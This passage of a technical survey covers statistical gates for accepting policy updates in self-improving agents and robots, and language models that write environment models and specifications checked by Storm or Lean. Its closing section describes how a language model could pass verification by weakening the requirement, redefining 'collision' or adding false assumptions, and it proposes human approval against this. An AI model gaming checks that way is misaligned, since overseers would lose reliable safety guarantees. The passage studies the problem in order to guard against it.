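None of the accepted updates broke the limits. But in 233 of the 256 rounds, at least one candidate met them all, so the range-based gate rejected a good update almost every time. Even at the first stage, the gate would have needed 4,229 pairs for each of three comparisons, or 25,374 episodes. The paired test needed at least 117 pairs per comparison.

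The paired gate's 31.6% is also mostly a matter of budget. Each new task adds a comparison, so the same 2,000 episodes have to cover more of them, and each test has to meet a stricter standard than the last. The formulas in the paper give the following numbers of pairs per comparison:

| Stage | Comparisons | Pairs available | Pairs needed without disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 333 | 117 |
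| 2 | 4 | 250 | 150 |
| 3 | 5 | 200 | 170 |
| 4 | 6 | 166 | 185 |

From the fourth stage on, a candidate that behaves exactly like the old policy on the old tasks can't pass. At most three of eight updates (37.5%) could therefore pass.

In a second experiment, the gates' decisions affected what the agent learned next. This "closed loop" again had 2,000 episodes per stage for testing:

| Rule | Updates accepted | Final success | Success lost on earlier tasks |
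|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Fine-tuning, no gate | 100% | 28.1% | 79.9 points |
| Replay, no gate | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Range-based gate | 0% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Paired gate | 37.1% | 59.6% | 0 points |

With replay, the agent keeps examples from earlier tasks and trains on them along with the new ones. The agent learned every task and forgot nothing, so the gate had no harmful updates to stop and only slowed learning. About 6% of replay updates broke the limits, all because they improved the newest task by less than 5 points.

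This result depends on a deliberately easy simulator, in which the agent always knows which object it is pushing. Gates may still be useful, since fine-tuning without one erased almost everything the agent had learned. But the result shows that a gate can avoid every mistake by preventing learning. Ma and Wu therefore want researchers to report missed opportunities, the share of rounds with an acceptable candidate in which the gate accepted none. For the paired gate in the closed loop, this share was 60.4%.

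Proof could replace part of the testing. If engineers can prove that an update doesn't change behaviour on old tasks, the gate only has to test the new task, and all 2,000 episodes would give 1,000 pairs for it. SafeAdapt's box would provide such a guarantee for a safety requirement, but not for success rates.

### Choosing what to compare with

A test that tolerates small losses also needs the right reference policy. If each candidate may be 5 points worse than its predecessor, ten updates can lose 50 points without any failing the test. Comparing every candidate with the first policy ignores later improvement. If success rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%, the last policy still passes because it is within 5 points of the first. Ma and Wu keep a reference policy for each task and replace it only when the test shows that the new policy is at least as good.

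The trials must also come from the real environment or a simulator that engineers trust. In another of their experiments, a program searched for good actions using a learned model that treated a curved relationship as a straight line. After 256 search steps, the model's predicted success rate was about 41 percentage points higher than the true one. Fresh random trials in the same model gave the same gap because they had the same error. When the true relationship was a straight line, the gap was below 1 point.

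### Why repeated tests need an error budget

As with repeated certificates, the risk of a wrong verdict grows with the number of tests. An agent that tests 20 useless updates at 95% confidence can have a 64% chance of accepting at least one. Checking results before the trials are complete also raises the risk. If a program applies a standard 5% test at ten evenly spaced points to a candidate that is no better than the old policy, the result will look significant at least once about 19% of the time.

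Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, deals with both problems for language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. For the first, the agent has an error budget for its whole lifetime. With a total budget $\delta_0$, test number $k$ may have an error probability of

$$\delta_k=\frac{\delta_0}{Z\,k\,\log^2(k+1)},\qquad Z\approx3.39$$

$Z$ makes the infinite series add up to exactly $\delta_0$, so the chance of ever accepting a bad update stays within this budget, even if the number of tests isn't known in advance. If $Z$ were 2 instead of 3.39, the allowed error could total 1.69 times the budget.

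For a total budget of 5% and a tolerance of 2 points, the paired test needs the following numbers of pairs without a disagreement:

| Test number | Permitted error | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | about 170 |
| 2 | 0.61% | about 250 |
| 10 | 0.026% | about 410 |
| 100 | 0.0007% | about 590 |

The hundredth test needs only three and a half times as many trials as the first, but later tests become much harder to pass if the policies often disagree or the number of trials is fixed.

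The second problem calls for anytime-valid statistics, which stay correct however often the program checks the results and whenever it stops. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) gives a simple version based on betting. The program starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and ignores pairs in which both policies had the same result. It multiplies its money by 1.5 when only the candidate succeeds and by 0.5 when only the old policy does. If the candidate is no better, the money doesn't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The program can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the money reaches 20 units, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one loss.

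This test allows a 5% chance of error for each candidate, so an agent that tests 100 useless candidates may still accept up to five on average. Combining it with the error budget solves both problems. The tenth candidate would then need about 3,900 units, or 21 wins in a row.

Sengupta uses a related tool, the confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. The gate accepts an edit only if the lower end of the interval for its gain is high enough after a deduction for how much the edit changes the situations the agent meets. Otherwise it keeps the old version, possibly indefinitely.

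Sengupta acknowledges that although each statistical tool has a published proof, nobody has proved that the combination works when the agent's own changes alter the data. The reported software-engineering runs left out this gate because it took too long, so they provide no evidence about how well it performs.

### False acceptance and false rejection

Most self-improving agents follow a simpler rule, keeping any change that raises the score on a small set of test problems. When ZayxShawn applied this greedy rule to small language models whose answers varied at random, the rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these changes brought no real improvement, and the weakest model lost almost 5 points of accuracy. The betting test accepted less than one change per run and left accuracy roughly unchanged.

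This caution made the betting test miss part of a real gain. ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, and removing it would raise accuracy by about 18 points. The betting test gained 14 points on average, while the greedy rule gained 18 but also accepted some harmful changes.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, look for a better balance. Their gate, TRUST, doesn't limit the chance of ever accepting a bad update. It limits the expected share of bad updates among the accepted ones, so each acceptance earns the gate some room for further mistakes. They tested five gates with two language models on three sets of problems, with 30 rounds in each run. Averaging their six settings gives:

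| Gate | Accepted updates that brought no gain | Useful updates accepted | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 46% | 51% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1% | 8% | 22.4 points |
| TRUST | 3% | 14% | 24.8 points |
| Limit on any error, Hoeffding test | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| Limit on any error, Bernstein test | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The two strictest gates made no mistakes, but they also made hardly any progress. The greedy gate ended only about 1 point behind TRUST, even though nearly half of its accepted updates were useless or harmful. However, its worst drop along the way averaged 5 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST. A robot works during those drops, so the final score alone would not reflect the accidents they cause.

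TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its experimental results. With the settings in these experiments, it allows up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lose 10 points or more. It also relies on an assumption about how much the agent benefits from seeing the same test problems repeatedly, and Gao and colleagues cannot determine the exact size of that effect from the data. Limiting the share of bad updates makes sense for delivery speed, where later gains can make up for a loss, but it is a poor criterion for collisions, where accepting even one policy that hits workers would be a serious failure.

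*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) reports a gate for simulated robot policies with only 0.001 false promotions per run. But in the one series of policies examined, every method that chose a version by its measured success did 5.6 to 10 points worse on new trials than taking the last version.

Whether a gate helps depends on the mix of good and bad updates it receives. Suppose a good update adds 2 points, a bad one subtracts 5 points, and a gate lets through 30% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. With eight good and two bad updates, the agent gains 6 points without the gate and 4.3 with it. With five of each, it loses 15 points without the gate and gains 1.75 with it. Better training methods, such as replay, reduce the need for a gate, but engineers still have to test the updates to know they are good.

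### When the old policy becomes the danger

All these gates keep the old policy when the evidence is insufficient. Some systems apply the same principle to single decisions. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) checks each prediction of an updated network that analyses graphs, and returns the old network's prediction if the new one might be too much worse. The guarantee only compares the new prediction with the old one. It therefore doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it also offers no protection if the old network is wrong.

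After the environment changes, the old policy may well be wrong. Suppose new forklift traffic raises the old policy's collision rate from 1% to 6% of deliveries, and a retrained candidate would collide in 2%. If their collisions are independent, the betting test needs roughly 300 pairs of deliveries, one by each policy in each pair, to show that the candidate is better. If the robot made these deliveries in the real warehouse, the old policy would cause about 18 collisions during the test and the candidate about 6. Rejecting the candidate for lack of evidence would keep the more dangerous policy in service.

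Real pairs are also hard to arrange because two deliveries never start in identical traffic. Ma and Wu list reliable physical resets as an unsolved problem. Their guarantee also doesn't cover changes that happen after the test.

A change during the test can also make the gate's decision unreliable. If the candidate won seven disagreements in a row before the forklifts arrived, one more win afterwards gives it the eight it needs, even though almost all the evidence comes from the old traffic. The program should therefore go back to 1 unit when a monitor detects a change.

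Under Yu's sensible rule, retraining a policy invalidates its recorded success rate, and the system can't rely on the new version until it has measured it. A change in the warehouse should also invalidate the rate, even if the policy stays the same. The old policy then has no priority over the candidate and must qualify again alongside it, while a verified fallback, such as driving at walking pace, takes over.

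Both policies should then be tested against an absolute limit on the collision rate. If the limit is 5% of deliveries, 59 deliveries without a collision are enough to show with 95% confidence that a policy meets it. The old policy, with a collision rate of 6%, would pass this test 2.6% of the time. Because the test is so short, the candidate would pass only 30% of the time, even though its rate of 2% is well below the limit. A longer test that allows a few collisions would reject the candidate less often, but the robot would spend more time on the fallback.

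## Using language models to write environment models and specifications

A robot that has fallen back to walking pace needs a model of the changed warehouse before it can plan a faster route. An engineer would normally write that model, but in the last part of Delgrange's agenda, a language model writes it.

### From a surprise to a new model

The proposed cycle works roughly like this:

1. **Restate the task.** Using human instructions or its first observations, the language model proposes a specification in temporal logic or splits the task into subtasks.
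2. **Write a model.** It describes how the environment now seems to behave, as a program in a language such as PRISM, which model checkers for probabilistic systems can read.
3. **Check.** A model checker such as Storm tests the program against the specification and may return a counterexample.
4. **Revise.** The language model uses this feedback to correct the program or propose other subtasks.
5. **Act.** The agent plans with the program or trains a policy in it, tries the result in the real environment, and starts again with the new data.

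Parts of this loop already exist. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, describes a system in which a language model writes an MDP and Storm computes the optimal policy. In another study it covers, GPT-4, released in 2023, never produced a formal model that compiled on the first attempt, though a checker catches such errors immediately.

A program also has an advantage over a neural network that predicts the next state, because people can inspect, replay and verify the program separately from the language model that wrote it (*Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, 2026).

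### A blocked corridor in PRISM

Suppose a fallen pallet blocks the main corridor. The specification requires the robot to reach the packing area without a collision, with a probability of at least 95%. The language model writes this draft:

```
mdp
module robot
  x : [0..4] init 0;
  // 0 dock, 1 corridor, 2 side aisle, 3 packing area, 4 collision
  [corridor] x=0 -> (x'=1);
  [aisle]    x=0 -> (x'=2);
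  [back]     x=1 -> (x'=0);
  [drive]    x=2 -> 0.99:(x'=2) + 0.01:(x'=4);
  [stay]     x>=3 -> true;
endmodule
```

Each command gives an action, a condition and the possible results. The condition `x=0` tests the robot's position, and the update `x'=1` changes it. The corridor leads only back to the dock because of the pallet.

The draft mistakenly leaves the robot in the side aisle after it drives through, so the robot can never reach the packing area. Storm calculates a maximum delivery probability of 0. After the language model changes `x'=2` to `x'=3` in the "drive" command, this probability rises to 99% and the program passes.

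But the pallet also blocks the forklifts, so they now use the side aisle too. Suppose the true risk of a collision there is 20%. The checker can't find this error, because the program is valid and meets the specification. A robot that plans with this program will drive into the side aisle among the forklifts.

A better model checker would not solve this, because model checking, as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) defines it, decides whether a formal model satisfies a specification, and someone must first write that model. A formal model that is consistent but false therefore passes. If the same language model writes both the formal model and the specification, one misunderstanding can affect both. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial, recommends simulating a model before checking it. An engineer who watched a few simulated trips might notice that the forklifts are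 missing.

### Testing the model against observations

A more systematic test compares the program with observations that the language model didn't see while writing it, because the program might fit only the recordings that the model did see. Suppose the robot makes ten trips through the side aisle and two end in a collision. If the risk were 1% per trip, as the program predicts, ten trips would produce two or more collisions only about 0.4% of the time, so the program is almost certainly wrong. A program that included forklifts would allow a safer test, because the robot could count them from the dock and compare the count with the prediction.

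*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examined how much a comparison with data can miss. Language models from the GPT-5.4 family wrote the rules of games as Python programs, and a program passed if it predicted every move in a sample of random games. In one board game, Aguilar Martín left a tie-break rule out of the description. The rule decided about half of the games between competent players but only 2.5% of random games, so a program without it could still pass. An agent that planned without the rule won 40.4% of 4,800 games, compared with 49.5% for an agent with the complete rules.

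The expected harm from such a gap is

$$\text{danger}=\text{play cost}\times(1-r)^N$$

The play cost is the drop in win rate, here about 9 points. The variable $r$ is the chance that one random game reveals the missing rule, and $N$ is the number of games in the test. At $r=2.5\%$, a 20-game test misses the rule 60% of the time and a 100-game test misses it 8% of the time.

More random data helps little if random behaviour almost never reaches the critical situation. In another game, a deliberately faulty model passed a test of 2,000 random games without a mismatch and then lost every game it was used for. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the error. In the warehouse, the held-out observations should therefore come from the robot's planned route. Nobody has a trusted planner for a warehouse that has just changed, so the robot would have to collect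 them by driving the route slowly itself.

Language models also don't always correct an error once it is exposed. In Aguilar Martín's tests, the models encoded the rules they were given but didn't infer the missing rule, even from examples chosen to show it.

### World models assembled from small programs

Other systems do infer rules from observations. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have a language model write hundreds of small programs, each describing one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The combined prediction is a weighted product:

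$$p(o)\ \propto\ \prod_i p_i(o)^{\theta_i}$$

Here $p_i(o)$ is the probability that program $i$ gives to the next observation $o$, and $\theta_i$ is the program's weight. Suppose one program gives a 90% chance that the aisle is clear and another gives 10%. The combined prediction is 50% if the weights are equal, and 75% if the second program has half the weight of the first. The learning algorithm fits the weights to the data, drops programs with very low weights, and repeats this as new data arrive.

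The method was tested on two Atari games, using demonstrations of fewer than 1,000 frames. In Montezuma's Revenge, the demonstration earned no points, but the agent that planned with the learned model scored 100. PPO still scored 0 after 20 million steps. The learned model had over 4,000 lines of code, whereas an older method, WorldCoder, produced a single program of under 100 lines.

On 1,000 held-out frames from random play, the model predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. Planning succeeded in 5 of 9 attempts. Removing the learned rules that exclude physically impossible scenes reduced this to 2 of 9 but lowered accuracy only to 30%. This is more evidence that average accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model is good enough to plan with.

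The learned model can also serve as a simulator. In one test, training in the model first reduced the number of real steps PPO needed to beat a random agent from about a million to about 200,000. However, the method needs an object detector, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adapt by hand for each game. They also didn't verify the model formally. Checking it with Storm would require translating its Python code into a finite MDP.

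### Proofs about learned rules

*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a complete loop so far. Its system plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with undisclosed rules and goals. A language model writes each suspected rule as a Python program that can agree with an observed transition, contradict it or not apply. After every batch of actions, the system retests all rules on all recorded transitions, and it can't continue exploring until it has revised or withdrawn every rule that fails. It then translates the resulting world model into the language of the proof checker Lean and proves theorems about it.

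Some of these theorems state that a level can't be won within a given budget. The proof assigns each state $w$ a number $V(w)$ that satisfies

$$V(w)\le \text{cost}(w,a)+V(w')$$

for every legal action $a$ leading to $w'$, with $V\le 0$ at the goal. Adding up the costs along any winning sequence shows that it costs at least $V(w_0)$, where $w_0$ is the starting state. If the bound is 19 and the budget is smaller, the level is impossible in the model.

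Lean accepted a proof in all six runs on two levels made impossible in this way, but only four of the bounds matched the real game. In the other two runs, the proofs were valid but the learned rules were wrong. The system revised its rules and proved the correct bounds after being told only that a win below its proved bound existed. Pan and colleagues prove that an impossibility result carries over to the game if the model can reproduce every optimal winning sequence, but an agent that doesn't know the game can't check this condition.

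The rules were good at detecting change. When Pan and colleagues altered a hidden mechanism in one game, none of the 4,031 transitions fit the old rules. But the change was large, with each click affecting at least 110 cells instead of 38. The games are also deterministic, so one mismatch refutes a rule, whereas one collision in a warehouse doesn't refute a predicted collision risk of 1%.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) also reports high accuracy, with exact predictions in all 24 test runs of 20 steps each. With so few runs, the true share of runs predicted exactly could still be as low as 86%.

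### Generated rewards and learned specifications

Language models can also write task specifications. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) use one model to turn a description and an image of the environment into a reward machine, and another to criticise it over several rounds. A person may approve or correct the result. The output includes Python code that detects events such as picking up a key, and a short description of each stage of the task. The policy receives the stage description as input, so it can reuse what it learned about one key when a new task involves another.

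A DQN agent using reward machines written by GPT-4o solved three long grid-world tasks on which the other methods made no progress. In a world similar to Minecraft, a PPO agent with a reward machine learned to gather wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, while PPO without the reward machine made little progress. Each result comes from three training runs.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues show that the generated rewards help agents learn, but not that the rewards are always correct. To measure correctness on 1,000 further tasks, they asked another language model to judge the output. Larger models did better, and one model was better at writing the reward machine's structure than the event-detection code. Errors in that code have the same effect as a collision sensor that misses light bumps, and a verifier that relies on the code's labels can't detect them. The paper leaves formal verification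 to future work.

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, start from a specification that is correct but too vague to learn from. Their method, AutoSpec, treats the task as a graph of regions to reach and areas to avoid. If the agent keeps failing on one part, AutoSpec tries four changes in turn:

- Shrink the target region or enlarge the area to avoid.
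- Add a waypoint.
- Restrict the region from which the agent attempts this part.
- Add a route through another region already in the graph.

Any run that satisfies AutoSpec's new specification provably satisfies the original too. In randomly generated environments with 100 rooms, success rose from about 20% to 60%. AutoSpec works out most of the changes from successful runs, so it can't help if the agent never succeeds at the failing part. The success rate may rise partly because the third change leaves out difficult starting positions, but a real robot can't always choose where it starts.

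A robot can also learn its task from demonstrations. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an underwater robot that should visit a shipwreck and a school of fish. The paper's algorithm merges points in a tree of demonstrations, as in the automata learning described earlier. A person supplies a safety rule, for example that the robot must leave any coral reef within one step.

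Merging the wrong points could break this rule. If the algorithm merged the point just before a reef with the point just after entering it, the learned task would allow two steps on coral in a row. The algorithm therefore tracks the state of the safety rule at every point and merges points only if that state is the same. Watanabe and colleagues prove that the learned task then never allows a violation, as long as the demonstrations contain none.

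A synthesis algorithm then computes strategies that complete the learned task whatever the environment does. These strategies offer different compromises between the robot's costs and the demonstrator's preferences. The robot can use the learned task in a new place, but someone must supply a game model of that place. The proof also covers only the safety rule. If every demonstration happened to visit the fish first, the learned task could wrongly include that order.

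### Coding agents that read the environment's code

Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary if a language model can read an accurate model of the environment. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra the source code of simulated environments. The agent wrote a policy as an ordinary program, tested it and revised it. The finished program ran without the language model and received the same observations as the policies it competed with.

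These programs beat standard model-free reinforcement learning in 15 of 16 online tasks. In a task that requires finding a key and opening a door, the coding agent needed 1,789 steps to reach 80% success, while the best learning method needed 400,000. The coding agent did worse on tasks that require precise movement. On a set of tasks with a simulated robot hand, it scored 17 on average, compared with 35 for imitating the recorded data.

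Without the source code, the coding agent did worse in eight of the 16 online tasks, better in three and equally well in five. The code made a much bigger difference when the agent had only recorded data and couldn't experiment. In one kitchen task, programs written with the code completed all four steps in 92% of episodes, compared with 3% for those written without it.

Zhang and colleagues also changed some environments. A policy for avoiding moving obstacles fell from 100% to 15% success on a smaller, randomised grid, and one revision without new trials restored it to 100%. In a simulated battle of 27 units against 30, a revised policy never won. For these revisions, the coding agent could read the new environment's code. After a pallet falls in a real warehouse, nobody can supply that code, so the agent has to work from a model that may leave out the forklifts.

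Reinforcement learning is therefore still useful for precise control and for environments that nobody can describe accurately. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with a written policy and training it further with reinforcement learning. They tested their policies but didn't verify them. A short program may be easier to verify than a neural network, as Zhu and colleagues showed with their simple controllers.

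### Who may change the specification

Suppose the robot's observations lead the language model to raise the collision risk in the side aisle from 1% to 20%. The corridor is still blocked, so the best possible delivery probability is 80% and no policy meets the 95% requirement. The language model can now make the check pass in several ways that have nothing to do with safety:

| Proposed change | Effect | Who should approve it |
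|---|---|---|
| Raise the side-aisle risk to 20% | Corrects the model | Automatic, if held-out observations agree |
| Forbid entering the aisle when a forklift is visible | Strengthens the specification | Automatic, if the task is still possible |
| Lower the requirement from 95% to 75% | Weakens the specification | A person |
| Count only collisions above 1 m/s | Weakens it by redefining a label | A person |
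| Assume that forklifts stay out of the aisle | Weakens it by adding an assumption | A person; reject it if observations contradict it |

New evidence can justify changing the model, because the model describes the warehouse, but it can't show that more collisions are acceptable. The logic-based repair of the minepump specification weakened a guarantee, but its designers had already decided which guarantee mattered less.

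A program can sort many of these proposals by checking whether any run satisfies the new LTL specification but violates the old one. If no such run exists, the new specification is at least as strict as the old one. Ambadkar and colleagues prove this for their four changes. Otherwise, the proposal goes to a person. The test must cover the whole formula, including its assumptions, and the definitions of labels such as "collision" must stay fixed.

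Weakening a specification is sometimes reasonable. For example, an operator who specified delivery through the main corridor would probably accept another route. But the language model can only guess this, so it should prompt the operator to confirm the change.

Delgrange also suggests using the verifier's results as a reward to train the language model. This could make the problem worse, because an environment model that omits forklifts passes verification more easily than an accurate one. The reward should therefore also depend on how well the environment model predicts held-out observations, and the language model should receive no reward for passing a specification that it has weakened itself.
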